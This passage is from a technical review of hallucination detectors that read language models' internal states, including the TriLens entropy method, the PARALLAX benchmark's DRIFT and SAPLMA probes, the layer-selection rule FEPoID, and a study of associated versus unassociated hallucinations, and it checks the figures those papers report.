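| Llama-3 8B | ICR Probe | 0.767 | 0.757 | 0.791 | 0.740 |
| Llama-3 8B | TriLens | **0.914** | **0.917** | **0.943** | **0.886** |

TriLens beat ICR Probe in all twelve combinations, by an average of 12.1 points on a scale of 0 to 100. It had the highest AUROC of the seven methods in eleven of them. The exception was TriviaQA with Qwen2.5, where SAPLMA, the single-layer probe, reached 0.830 and TriLens reached 0.810. A linear classifier on the same entropies also beat ICR Probe in all twelve combinations, so the lead doesn't depend on the neural network.

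The size of the lead is less certain. The four ICR Probe values for Gemma-2 match those in Zhang and colleagues' paper to three decimals. A new run on newly sampled questions would be unlikely to reproduce all four, so Yang and colleagues may have copied them from a test on different data. For the other two models, Yang and colleagues give two sets of ICR Probe values, one of which also matches Zhang and colleagues' figures. The average lead is 12.1 points with either set. Yang and colleagues also don't specify which layers they used for SAPLMA, so it is unclear from the table how TriLens compares with a probe on a well-chosen layer.

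TriLens transferred well between datasets. When Yang and colleagues trained on one dataset and tested on another, the AUROCs averaged 0.848 with TriLens, 0.738 with ICR Probe and 0.678 with SAPLMA. These averages were lower than those from training and testing on the same dataset, by 0.059 for TriLens, 0.087 for ICR Probe and 0.100 for SAPLMA. TriLens's smaller drop fits the idea that a detector given only a few numbers per layer has less room to learn a dataset's peculiarities. But all four datasets consist of prepared questions and answers in English, and HaluEval takes its questions from HotpotQA, so the datasets may share some of those peculiarities.

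### What each part adds

To find out whether all three entropies are useful, Yang and colleagues trained the classifier on different subsets. The averages over the twelve combinations are:

| Features | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Residual stream | 0.868 |
| Residual stream and feed-forward output | 0.893 |
| Residual stream and attention output | 0.897 |
| All three | 0.909 |
| All three, plus the divergence between attention and feed-forward | 0.911 |

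The residual stream alone provides about two thirds of the lead over ICR Probe. Adding either attention or the feed-forward output improved the result in every combination of model and dataset, and using all three improved it further. Attention helped more than the feed-forward output in nine combinations, the exceptions being Qwen2.5 on TriviaQA and Llama-3 on TriviaQA and HotpotQA. TriviaQA questions come without a passage, so a model has to answer them from its weights, which may be why the feed-forward output matters more there.

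The last row adds the JSD between the attention and feed-forward distributions at each layer, which measures more directly how much the two parts disagree. Adding it raised the average by only about 0.001. If false answers differ from true ones mainly because the two parts favour different tokens, the entropies must already capture most of that difference.

TriLens has three times as many inputs as a detector that uses only the residual stream, which could help a classifier even if the extra inputs added no new information. As a control, Yang and colleagues gave the classifier three copies of the residual-stream entropy. The copies made no difference to a linear classifier, since a weighted sum gains nothing from repeated inputs. With the neural network, which is a stricter test, the average rose from 0.817 to 0.829 with the copies and to 0.869 with the three different entropies.

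They also compressed the three entropies to the original number of inputs with principal component analysis, which replaces correlated features with a smaller set of combinations. This version reached 0.853, so the parts add information even without more inputs. Averaging the three entropies at each layer gave 0.811, slightly worse than using the residual stream alone, so the classifier evidently needs inputs that distinguish the parts.

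The full detector averages 0.869 in these control runs, compared with 0.909 in the main table, although the paper describes the same features and the same kind of network. Yang and colleagues don't explain the difference. With the lower figure, the detector's average lead over ICR Probe would be about eight points.

### Entropy compared with divergence from the final layer

DoLa chooses tokens by contrasting an early prediction with the final one. Yang and colleagues turned the divergence behind this method into a detector, which gives one number per layer:

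f(l) = JSD( lens(x(l)), lens(x(L)) )

Here L is the last layer. They trained the same neural network on these divergences, on the TriLens entropies, and on both together. The AUROCs below closely match those of Llama-3-8B in the main results, so the comparison apparently covers only that model. The second column comes from the test of separate parts and shows the residual-stream entropy alone:

| Dataset | Divergence | Residual-stream entropy | TriLens | TriLens and divergence |
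|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.762 | 0.871 | 0.914 | 0.916 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.854 | 0.898 | 0.916 | 0.917 |
| HotpotQA | 0.893 | 0.912 | 0.943 | 0.942 |
| TriviaQA | 0.868 | 0.854 | 0.886 | 0.886 |

TriLens beat the divergences on every dataset, by an average of 0.07. Part of this gap comes from TriLens reading three places in each layer, while the divergences use only the residual stream. Entropy from the residual stream alone, with the same number of features as the divergences, beat them by 0.04 on average, though the divergences did slightly better on TriviaQA.

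Adding the divergences to TriLens raised the average AUROC by less than 0.001, which is evidence against treating a late flip as a separate warning sign. When two tokens swap probabilities, this affects the divergence but not the entropy. If such swaps were common in false answers and rare in true ones, the divergences should have added information that the entropies lacked.

Yang and colleagues attribute the large gap on HaluEval to early convergence. They say the intermediate predictions on this dataset already match the final one, so the divergence is close to zero for both right and wrong answers. Entropy can still separate the answers. If every layer predicts (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) for one answer and (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) for another, all the divergences are zero, but the entropies are 0.39 and 1.09 nats.

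This can be only part of the explanation. If the divergences were all zero, their AUROC would be 0.5 instead of 0.762. Every layer would also have the same residual-stream entropy, so using all the layers would work no better than using one. But for Llama-3 on HaluEval, the best single layer reached 0.727 and all the layers together reached 0.871. A simpler reason for entropy's general advantage is that the divergences measure how far each earlier prediction is from the final one, but not how certain the final one is.

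### The most informative depth

Yang and colleagues also measured how well the residual-stream entropy at each layer, used alone, separates right answers from wrong ones. The best layer varied widely. This table lists the best layers, with the AUROC in brackets. Layers count from zero, so the last one is layer 27 in Qwen2.5, 31 in Llama-3 and 41 in Gemma-2.

| Model | HaluEval | SQuAD 2.0 | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
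|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21 (0.633) | 4 (0.733) | 27 (0.760) | 27 (0.720) |
| Llama-3 8B | 10 (0.727) | 11 (0.754) | 31 (0.864) | 31 (0.834) |
| Gemma-2 9B | 1 (0.699) | 2 (0.749) | 40 (0.788) | 40 (0.803) |

On HotpotQA and TriviaQA, the best layer was the last or the one before it. For Qwen2.5 and Llama-3 it was the last, so the best single-layer score was the entropy of the model's ordinary output, which requires no logit lens. For Llama-3 on TriviaQA, this entropy alone gave most of the full detector's performance. It scored 0.834, compared with 0.854 for the residual-stream entropies of all layers and 0.886 for the full detector.

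The early peaks in Gemma-2 need a different explanation. After two or three of 42 layers, the model has probably not yet retrieved the relevant fact, and Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens often decodes early layers badly. Entropy at that depth more likely reflects the wording of an answer than uncertainty about whether it is true.

Ali and colleagues found that entropy profiles depend strongly on the kind of text. They asked models for poems, scientific pieces and chat logs on the same topics, and a simple nearest-neighbour classifier distinguished the three formats from these profiles with an AUROC of about 0.98. The usual shape of the profile also differed between model families. In GPT models, entropy started high and fell gradually, while in Llama models it started low, rose to a long plateau and fell near the end. The expectation that a model grows steadily more certain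 with depth when it gives a good answer therefore doesn't hold for every model.

### Answers the model did not write

The main weakness of the TriLens experiment is that its results come from teacher-forced passes over prepared answers. HaluEval, for example, supplies a right answer to each question and a wrong one that ChatGPT wrote. HotpotQA and TriviaQA don't come with wrong answers, and Yang and colleagues don't describe how they prepared the examples from those datasets.

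When two answers follow the same question, the model's states are identical until the first token where the answers differ. Entropy at the end of the question therefore can't distinguish them. Any difference must arise after the model has processed some of the supplied text, and it may be a reaction to that text. For example, an unexpected word could make the next predictions less certain.

Yang and colleagues describe such a situation when they explain the mechanism. They suggest that after the supplied text has committed the answer to a wrong token, the feed-forward part may retrieve the right one at some layer, making the prediction uncertain again. This conflict could be much weaker or absent if the model itself had ranked the wrong token first.

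The HaluEval results are some evidence against the simplest version of this objection. The perplexity of the supplied answers had an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.59, so the wrong answers were not obviously surprising. But perplexity averages over the whole answer, and one unexpected name in an otherwise predictable sentence may hardly change it. Perplexity also had a higher AUROC on TriviaQA, at 0.70 to 0.75.

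A trained classifier may also extract more information from the output probabilities than perplexity does. Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained one on summary statistics of an answer's token probabilities, such as their lowest value and their trend. Without using hidden states, it reached an AUROC of 0.87 on their version of HaluEval, and 0.52 and 0.76 on two datasets of freely written answers. They also found that supplied answers can inflate AUROCs by up to 0.43. The TriLens experiment has no comparable classifier as a baseline.

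Answer length is another possible shortcut. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that simple rules based on length can match or beat elaborate detectors such as semantic entropy. If the wrong answers in a benchmark tend to be full sentences and the right ones short phrases, the entropy after the last token would differ between the two groups for reasons unrelated to truth.

The choice of token seems to matter a lot. For Llama-3 on TriviaQA, the final-layer entropy that TriLens uses had an AUROC of 0.834, while a baseline that normalises the output entropy for the answer's length had 0.593. Yang and colleagues say only that they apply a fixed rule to the positions they score. If they read the last token, the entropy measures the model's uncertainty about what comes after the answer, not the answer itself.

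The closest existing test on live generation comes from Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*. They had the same three models, among others, answer TriviaQA questions and used GPT-4o to judge the answers. From the logit lens at every layer, they computed the entropy, the rank and probability of the token the model wrote, and whether that token was among the most probable ones. They trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on these features. They also trained random forests on the hidden state of one layer at the first answer token. The table compares the AUROCs with those of TriLens on prepared answers:

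| Model | TriLens, prepared answers | Lens features, model's own answers | Best single layer, model's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0.886 | 0.790 | 0.647 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.911 | 0.747 | 0.616 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.810 | 0.826 | 0.774 |

The results on the models' own answers are much lower for Llama-3 and Gemma-2, but slightly higher for Qwen2.5. The studies differ in their features, their classifiers and where the answers came from, so we can't use the gaps to measure the effect of teacher forcing. The results on the models' own answers still show that predictions decoded at every layer contain useful information about a model's errors.

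Liu and colleagues also found that the most important single features were the final layer's entropy and the negative log-probability of the chosen token. But in all six models, classifiers that used only the earlier layers had higher AUROCs than classifiers that used only the final layer. This supports using more than the final layer, although the earlier layers also supplied many more features.

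The low scores for single layers are weaker evidence. For Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5, the classifier on one layer's hidden state had higher accuracy but lower AUROC than the one on lens features. Liu and colleagues may have calculated its AUROC from yes-or-no predictions instead of graded scores, which would lower it. Random forests are also poorly suited to information spread over thousands of hidden-state entries, which a linear probe can combine easily.

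Ali and colleagues tested residual-stream entropy alone on MMLU answers from a Llama model and a Gemma model. Their nearest-neighbour classifier separated right from wrong answers with AUROCs between 0.67 and 0.74, depending on the model and the prompt. These values are well below those of TriLens, though a stronger classifier might do better.

To settle the question, researchers could have the three models generate several answers of their own to each TriviaQA and HotpotQA question, and have an independent judge mark them. They would record the same entropies at the same positions and compare right and wrong answers to the same question. Baselines would need to include answer length, the final layer's entropy and a linear probe on the best layer, all with the same training data.

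Each model should also read the answers that the other two wrote. If TriLens worked on those answers but failed on the model's own answers, it would be detecting a conflict between the text and what the model would have written. If it worked equally well on both, this explanation would be much weaker.

The method would still be useful for checking another system's text under the first outcome. *Grounding Probes* (2026) trains detectors on the hidden states of a model that reads responses from six other models. The average AUROC over the six was 0.896. But such a detector may miss errors that the reading model would have made itself.

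## PARALLAX and the comparison with single-layer probes

Most of the studies so far test a few detectors on their own selection of answers, so their scores are hard to compare. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu ran 22 detectors on the same six datasets, using Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers. They then tested the leading detectors, including SAPLMA (the single-layer probe) and a trajectory classifier they designed, on 11 more models and two of the datasets.

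They also built a control that reads only text and never looks inside a model. Its AUROCs are in the last column:

| Dataset | Subject | Answers | Source of answers, according to the paper | Text control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | General questions | 500 | Supplied | 0.98 |
| MedHallu | Medicine | 500 | Supplied | 0.71 |
| Legal | Court cases | 499 | Supplied | 0.89 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 1,634 | Supplied | 0.69 |
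| RAGTruth | Questions and news with source texts | 500 | Live generation | – |
| HaluBench | Several domains | 500 | Live generation | 0.77 |

### A control that reads only text

The control turns each answer into a vector of word weights, in which words that are rare in the dataset count for more. It then computes a cosine similarity:

s = cos( weights of the hallucinated answer, weights of the reference answer )

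As printed, this formula gives one value per question, so it can't rank a right answer against a wrong one. Hussain and Kantarcioglu presumably compare each answer they test with the reference. In an example from HaluEval, the right answer is "U.S. Highway 60" and the false one is "U.S. Highway 70". If all words have equal weight, the right answer has a similarity of 1 to the reference and the false answer 2/3.

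On this reading, the control uses the reference answer to compute its score. A correct answer copied from the reference always scores 1, and a false answer with different words scores less. The AUROC of 0.98 therefore doesn't show that a detector without the reference could do as well.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu argue that a detector could exploit the wording because the prompt contains both the right and the false answer. But *HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) doesn't require this format. Its own test of whether models could recognise the false answers showed them only one answer at a time, chosen at random. This leak may come partly from how Hussain and Kantarcioglu built their prompts.

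PARALLAX treats a detector's AUROC as an artifact if it is within 0.05 of the control's. This rule is crude because two methods can have the same AUROC while relying on different information.

They got better evidence by keeping the HaluEval questions but having the model write its own answers. The AUROC of their trajectory classifier then fell from 0.96 to 0.62, so the supplied answers had evidently made the task much easier, whatever cue the classifier was using.

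### Differences between layers and the layers themselves

The trajectory classifier is called DRIFT. It reads the hidden states at 60%, 70%, 80% and 85% of the model's depth, which are layers 48, 56, 64 and 68 in Llama-3.3-70B. It averages each layer's states over the tokens of the answer, which gives the vectors h_1 to h_4. For each of the six pairs of layers, it computes

features(a, b) = [ h_b − h_a, cos(h_a, h_b), ‖h_b − h_a‖ ]

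Each vector has 8,192 entries, so the six pairs give 6 × 8,194 = 49,164 features. A linear classifier learns from labelled answers which features indicate a hallucination.

To find out whether the differences matter, Hussain and Kantarcioglu also trained a version called DRIFT-concat. It places the averaged hidden states next to each other in one long vector, without subtracting them. They compared both versions with SAPLMA on all 12 models. These are the mean AUROCs:

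| Detector | What it reads | HaluBench | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRIFT | Differences between four upper layers | 0.879 | 0.669 |
| DRIFT-concat | Hidden states of three upper layers | 0.883 | 0.718 |
| SAPLMA | Hidden state of one layer | 0.879 | 0.706 |

On HaluBench, the three detectors were practically equal. On TruthfulQA, DRIFT-concat did better than DRIFT for all 12 models, and SAPLMA did better than DRIFT for 11 of them. The gap between DRIFT-concat and DRIFT was largest for Qwen3-32B, where the researchers had to extract the hidden states a second time because of numerical errors. Without that model, DRIFT-concat still leads DRIFT by 0.040.

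The algebra of linear classifiers helps to explain these results. With two layers, a classifier on the difference computes

v · (h_2 − h_1) = v · h_2 − v · h_1

A linear classifier on the concatenated states can reproduce one that applies weights v to the difference h_2 − h_1 by giving h_2 the weights v and h_1 the weights −v. It can also give the two layers unrelated weights, which a classifier on differences can't do. With four layers, the weights of a classifier on differences must add up to zero across the layers. Subtracting layers therefore gives a linear classifier no new information, but it can remove information that the layers share.

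Suppose one entry of the hidden state is 2 for true answers and 0 for false ones in all the upper layers. Every difference between layers in that entry is zero, so DRIFT can't use it, while DRIFT-concat and SAPLMA can. If instead a layer between h_1 and h_2 writes the 2 into the residual stream, all the detectors can use it if they read a layer after that point.

DRIFT did not beat DRIFT-concat, as it should have if using differences made the classifier easier to train by removing variation unrelated to truth. The results therefore indicate that detection relies on what the upper layers contain, not on how the hidden state changes between them.

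The two versions aren't perfectly matched, because DRIFT-concat leaves out the layer at 85% and DRIFT has 12 nonlinear features (the cosines and distances). Both differences should favour DRIFT, so they don't weaken the conclusion. Once the hidden states are available, DRIFT takes about 1.2 seconds per answer, compared with 0.1 seconds for SAPLMA.

The experiment doesn't test several kinds of trajectory. DRIFT starts at 60% of the model's depth, so it can't detect changes between early and late layers. None of the 22 methods trains a classifier on decoded predictions from every layer, as TriLens does with entropies. The closest is a score based on DoLa, which compares early and late predictions without training. Its AUROCs ranged from 0.50 to 0.62.

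The algebra doesn't extend to entropies, because a linear classifier can't calculate the entropy of a decoded prediction from the hidden state, even though the hidden state fully determines it. An entropy curve could therefore help a linear classifier that already has the hidden states.

### One layer or four

Hussain and Kantarcioglu also compared individual layers of Llama-3.3-70B with the full version of DRIFT:

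| Layer (of 80) | TruthfulQA | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.611 | 0.741 |
| 32 | 0.643 | 0.793 |
| 48 | 0.694 | 0.862 |
| 56 | 0.709 | 0.882 |
| 64 | 0.718 | 0.895 |
| 68 | 0.711 | 0.898 |
| All four upper layers | 0.729 | 0.915 |

On TruthfulQA, the gain from using four layers instead of the best single one was 0.011, even smaller than the 0.017 on HaluBench. The table stops at layer 68, so it can't show whether the last layers perform worse, as other studies have found.

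SAPLMA also uses one layer of this model, but it scored 0.751 on TruthfulQA and 0.911 on HaluBench, higher than every individual layer in the table. One likely reason is that SAPLMA uses only the last token, while DRIFT averages over the whole answer. On TruthfulQA, SAPLMA beat the best individual layer by 0.033, three times the gain from using four layers.

### Who wrote the answers

Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe HaluBench and RAGTruth as live generation, in which the model responds freely. But the papers that introduced these datasets show that other systems or people wrote the answers.

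*Lynx* (Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues, 2024) introduced HaluBench to test a model that checks answers against a supplied passage. Of its 14,900 examples, 10,000 are questions and answers from HaluEval, 900 come from RAGTruth, and 4,000 come from four datasets on finance, medicine and reading comprehension, with 1,000 from each. Half of those 4,000 keep the original answer. In the other half, GPT-4o changed the answer slightly so that it contradicts the passage.

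Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) built *RAGTruth* from answers by GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral 7B and three Llama 2 chat models. None of these is among the 12 models that Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested in PARALLAX. The hallucinations arose naturally, but the tested models only read them in other models' answers and did not produce them.

Two results in PARALLAX fit this correction. The text control reaches 0.77 on HaluBench, but about 0.50 for live generation in an illustration in the paper. The Answer Expectation detector, which according to the paper works only with supplied answers, has an AUROC of 0.97 on HaluBench.

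The comparison of DRIFT, DRIFT-concat and SAPLMA is still useful because all three were tested on the same answers. But it measures how well they detect errors in text the model didn't write. The only direct test on a model's own answers is the second HaluEval experiment, where DRIFT reached 0.62. Hussain and Kantarcioglu don't report a matching score for SAPLMA.

Supplied answers also put methods that sample new answers at a disadvantage, as they did in Aiersilan's experiment. One such method, INSIDE, measures how much the hidden states of the new answers vary. Its AUROC of 0.50 on HaluBench is weak evidence of how well it would work on a model's own answers.

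### Why RAGTruth is harder

On RAGTruth, DRIFT had an AUROC of 0.47 and SAPLMA 0.46, so neither did better than chance. Live generation can't explain why RAGTruth is so much harder than HaluBench, since neither dataset contains the tested models' own answers. The kind of error is a more likely reason.

The answers in RAGTruth average 131 words, and a faulty answer contains fewer than two false passages on average. If 10 of the 131 words are false, the other 121 contribute more than 92% of a hidden state averaged over the answer. The last token may also be far from the error. By contrast, many answers in HaluBench are short phrases that are either entirely right or entirely wrong.

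As in research on summaries, the labels also count unsupported statements as hallucinations even if they may be true. Niu and colleagues cite an answer that says a restaurant accepts credit cards, although nothing in the source supports this. A probe that detects false statements would miss such hallucinations when the statements are true.

A detector could also score above chance on RAGTruth by recognising the task instead of the hallucinations. One task is to describe a restaurant or bar from structured data, and 69% of those answers contain hallucinations, compared with about 30% for the other tasks. A detector that only recognised this task would have an AUROC of about 0.68 on the full dataset. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe their sample as news and questions, so they may have avoided this problem by leaving the task out.

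### Scores that don't agree

PARALLAX states that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but its main table contains two exceptions. A classifier that measures how much the hidden states vary over ten sampled answers scored 0.78, and PRISM, a probe that uses a prompt about truth, scored 0.39. Either RAGTruth isn't the unsolved benchmark that the paper describes, or the 0.78 is a mistake and other values in the table may be wrong too.

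The paper also describes HalluShift as near chance, but its stand-in for HalluShift, a cosine distance between two layers, had an AUROC of 0.31 on HaluBench. The signal was reversed because the hidden state changed direction more between the two layers for right answers than for wrong ones, and changing the score's sign would give 0.69. Hussain and Kantarcioglu make this adjustment for the classifier based on sampled answers, which scored 0.27 on TruthfulQA, but not for HalluShift.

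Chain-of-Embedding found the opposite in its experiment, where wrong answers had the larger angles. A fixed rule about the size of the change could therefore work on one model or dataset and fail on another.

DRIFT's own scores differ between parts of the paper. The last column gives the results when the training and test data came from the same dataset in an experiment on transfer:

| Dataset | Main results | Verification | Transfer experiment |
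|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| MedHallu | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.40 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.73 | – | 0.60 |
| HaluBench | 0.915 | 0.915 | 0.80 |

The transfer experiment's value for HaluEval is close to the 0.62 from live generation, so the experiment may use different answers or settings. This wouldn't explain the two values for MedHallu in the other columns. The comparison across 12 models avoids some of these problems because it shows a consistent pattern on TruthfulQA, but small differences between the three detectors are weak evidence.

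SAPLMA's score on HaluEval, which Hussain and Kantarcioglu report as 0.54, is the hardest to reconcile with other work. In the TriLens paper, Yang and colleagues list values from 0.73 to 0.81 for other models. Aiersilan trained similar probes on supplied answers and obtained 0.997 or 0.998 for all three models.

The score also conflicts with SAPLMA's 0.91 on HaluBench, since most of HaluBench comes from HaluEval. The prompt format could explain the conflict. If a prompt contains both the correct and the false answer, the last token's hidden state reflects both, and a probe may not be able to distinguish the answer it should classify from the other one.

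The choice of layer could matter too, but the paper says in one passage that SAPLMA reads the last layer and in another that the researchers chose the layer by cross-validation.

Different prompts can't fully explain the gaps between papers. On TruthfulQA with Llama 3.1 8B, SAPLMA had an AUROC of 0.656 in PARALLAX, while Aiersilan's linear probe scored 0.914. Both studies compressed the model's weights to four bits. Aiersilan used only 400 answers, kept 20% of them for testing, and reported the layer with the best test result. This inflates the score somewhat, but probably not by 0.26.

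A shared set of answers, labels and scoring code would remove many of these discrepancies. *OpenHalDet* (2026) offers one for detectors that use sampled answers, output probabilities or internal states.

### Answer length and faulty labels

When a model writes its own answers, a detector's score can depend heavily on how researchers label them, as *The Illusion of Progress* shows. Many researchers label answers automatically with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with a reference:

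F1 = 2 · P · R / (P + R)

Here P is the share of the answer's words that are in that sequence, and R is the share of the reference's words that are in it. Under a common rule, an answer is a hallucination if its F1 is below 0.3.

This rule penalises long answers. Suppose the reference is "Canberra" and the model replies "The capital of Australia is Canberra". One of the six words matches, so P is 1/6 and R is 1. F1 is 2/7, or about 0.29, so the rule labels this correct answer as a hallucination. It does the same to every answer of six or more words when the reference is a single word.

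The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B answer questions from three datasets, and labelled the answers using both ROUGE-L and GPT-4o mini as a judge. Three people also checked 200 of Mistral's answers, including many on which the two methods disagreed. Compared with these human judgments, ROUGE-L's labels had a precision of 0.40 and GPT-4o mini's had a precision of 0.74.

The choice of labels had a large effect on the detectors' scores. For Mistral on questions from Google searches, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.852 with the ROUGE labels and 0.584 with the judge's labels. The paper reports this as a fall of 45.9%, but it divides the difference by the lower score. Relative to the score with the ROUGE labels, the fall is 31%.

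Wrong answers also tended to be longer when the judge assigned the labels, so length is partly a real signal. With five solved examples in the prompt, the length of a single answer had an average AUROC of 0.671 for Llama and 0.693 for Mistral. EigenScore, the measure that INSIDE uses, reached 0.747 and 0.694. Its correlation with answer length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, so it may largely measure length indirectly.

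The same pattern occurs in HaluEval, where false answers tend to be longer than right ones. This may be partly because Li and colleagues allowed ChatGPT to make each false answer about five words longer.

This difference in length could help any detector that reads the supplied answers, since hidden states contain information about a token's position. PARALLAX has no baseline that uses only answer length, so we can't tell from its results how much of the signal on HaluEval or HaluBench comes from this difference.

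### Where the best layer lies

In PARALLAX, DRIFT reads layers between 60% and 85% of every model's depth. Other studies have found the best layer much earlier in some models.

Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe a detector called DRIFT ("Detecting Representational Inconsistencies for Factual Truthfulness"), which is unrelated to the DRIFT in PARALLAX. Despite its name, it uses the hidden states of one intermediate layer rather than comparing layers. It trains a small transformer on these states to predict whether the model's own answer is correct, with GPT-4o providing the labels.

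The table shows the best single layer in three of the studies:

| Study | Model and dataset | Best layer | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aiersilan | Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | 13 of 32 | 41% |
| Bhatnagar and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, WebQuestions | 14 of 32 | 44% |
| Aiersilan | Qwen2.5 7B, TruthfulQA | 19 of 28 | 68% |
| Bhatnagar and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B, WebQuestions | 20 of 28 | 71% |
| Bhatnagar and colleagues | Gemma-3 4B, WebQuestions | 28 of 35 | 80% |
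| Hussain and Kantarcioglu | Llama-3.3 70B, TruthfulQA | 64 of 80 | 80% |
| Hussain and Kantarcioglu | Llama-3.3 70B, HaluBench | 68 of 80 | 85% |

The two studies that include Qwen2.5 7B found nearly the same best layer for it, although one used supplied answers and the other used the model's own answers. The smaller Llama models have their best layer before the middle, outside the range that DRIFT reads in PARALLAX.

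Using a layer close to the best one may lower performance only slightly. Aiersilan found that performance rises through the early layers, stays nearly level in the second half of the network, and declines slightly at the end. He estimates that using one fixed layer per model would lower the AUROC by at most 0.02 compared with choosing the best layer for each dataset.

Bhatnagar and colleagues obtained AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.94 on four datasets, though these are somewhat optimistic because they used the best-performing layer for each combination. A detector they trained on layer 19 of Qwen2.5 7B still reached 0.75 to 0.93 on datasets it had not seen. DRIFT transferred much less well in PARALLAX, where most scores were close to 0.5 when the training and test datasets differed.

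Bhatnagar and colleagues think their detector can detect when a model lacks the relevant knowledge, but not when the model learned something false in training or made a reasoning mistake.

### Choosing a layer automatically

Testing every layer requires labelled answers and a separate probe for each layer. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents a rule for picking the layer without labels. The rule is based on intrinsic dimension, the smallest number of dimensions needed to describe how a set of vectors is spread out.

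To estimate it, they find the nearest and second-nearest neighbour of each answer's hidden state and divide the second distance by the first. In a space with many dimensions, the second neighbour is usually only slightly farther away than the first, so the ratio μ is close to 1. If d is the intrinsic dimension, the ratios follow the density

f(μ) = d · μ^(−(d+1))

For N answers, the most likely value of d is then

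d = N / Σ ln μ_i

For example, ratios of 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 give d = 3/0.54, or about 5.6. (Wang and colleagues fit a line to the ratios instead, which serves the same purpose.)

The intrinsic dimension often has one peak in the middle layers and a higher one near the end. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first peak reflects meaning and the second reflects the choice of the next word. Their rule, FEPoID, selects the first peak that is not followed by a steady rise to a higher value over the next seven layers.

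They tested the rule on answers that the models wrote themselves, with about 9,000 training examples for each question-answering dataset. These are the average AUROCs for probes on the last token, using three ways to choose the layer:

| Method of choosing the layer | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| FEPoID | 0.725 | 0.853 |
| Lowest validation loss | 0.725 | 0.846 |
| Most consistent training gradients | 0.603 | 0.744 |

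Choosing the layer by a bad criterion lowered the AUROC by 0.11 to 0.12, so this choice can decide whether a trajectory classifier beats a probe. Researchers can avoid this without a special rule by training a probe on each layer and keeping the one with the lowest validation loss, which worked almost as well as FEPoID and took about 30 seconds. On two summarisation datasets, FEPoID's advantage was clearer, with an average AUROC for Mistral of 0.771, compared with 0.712 for validation loss.

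### Which token to read

For Llama, the choice of token mattered more than the choice between the two good layer-selection methods. Wang and colleagues noticed that Llama often kept writing after it answered the question. When asked where in Missouri a radio station is located, it named the Ozark Mountains and then repeated the location until it reached the length limit. In another case, it first answered "No" but ended with "So the answer is yes".

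They therefore cut each answer after its first sentence and read the last token of that sentence. With FEPoID, the average AUROC rose from 0.725 to 0.875 for Llama, but only from 0.853 to 0.869 for Mistral, which usually stopped after one sentence. Most of the difference in AUROC between the two models had come from the text after the first sentence.

The models wrote these answers themselves, so the results also show that a single-layer probe can work well in live generation. DRIFT's score of 0.62 in the second HaluEval experiment is therefore not a general limit on detecting hallucinations from hidden states.

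The choice of token also complicates comparisons with SAPLMA, because DRIFT, ICR Probe and Chain-of-Embedding average over the whole answer. Researchers would have to give both kinds of detector the same tokens to isolate the benefit of using more layers.

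## Rare facts and hard questions as a confounder

Language models make more mistakes about obscure subjects and on hard questions, so a detector can get a high AUROC by recognising obscurity or difficulty, even if it can't tell a true answer from a false one when both concern equally obscure subjects. Obscurity and difficulty are then confounders, because they correlate with both the detector's score and the model's errors. Comparing two detectors on the same tokens doesn't remove this problem.

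*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct case that this happens. It argues that internal signals mainly reflect whether a model is using stored knowledge about the subject of a question, and that a model can use such knowledge and still give a false answer.

### Associated and unassociated hallucinations

A model that has processed a lot of text about Barack Obama has learned a strong link between him and Chicago. The link helps when a question asks where he began his political career. It does harm when the model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", since his birthplace is Honolulu. Cheang and colleagues call this an associated hallucination, a false answer that comes from a strong learned link to the subject. (Their own example of a correct answer is that Obama studied in Chicago, but he studied elsewhere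 and later taught there.)

An unassociated hallucination depends little on what the model has learned about the subject. For example, a model that completes "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland" may have no information about her and be producing a plausible city.

To sort real errors into these two kinds, Cheang and colleagues took facts about people from Wikidata, a public database. The prompts asked for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral 7B wrote their own answers, always choosing the most probable token. For each wrong answer, the researchers blocked attention to the tokens of the person's name and measured how far the output moved:

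shift = JSD( normal output, output with the name blocked )

An error counts as associated if its shift is larger than the average shift for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. These are the counts for LLaMA-3-8B:

| Answer | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3,506 | 28.5% |
| Associated hallucination | 1,406 | 11.4% |
| Unassociated hallucination | 7,381 | 60.0% |

Associated hallucinations make up 16% of the errors, but this figure depends on the threshold. An error with a shift just below the average for correct answers counts as unassociated, even though the model relied on the name about as much as in a typical correct answer.

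The mixture also changes with the subject's popularity, which Cheang and colleagues measured by monthly views of the person's Wikipedia page. In the least popular of three groups, 5% of answers were correct, 1% were associated hallucinations and 94% were unassociated ones. In the most popular group, the shares were 52%, 14% and 34%. Associated hallucinations therefore rose from about 1% of errors to about 29%.

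### Why associated errors resemble recall

Cheang and colleagues build on a three-step account of factual recall. The early layers collect information about the subject at the tokens of its name. Attention in the middle layers carries this information to the last token of the prompt. The upper layers then extract the requested attribute.

An associated hallucination can go through the same steps as a correct answer but end with the wrong attribute, such as the city where Obama built his career instead of his birthplace. When the researchers corrupted the hidden states of the name or the last token, the output changed in similar ways for correct answers and associated hallucinations. It changed much less for unassociated hallucinations.

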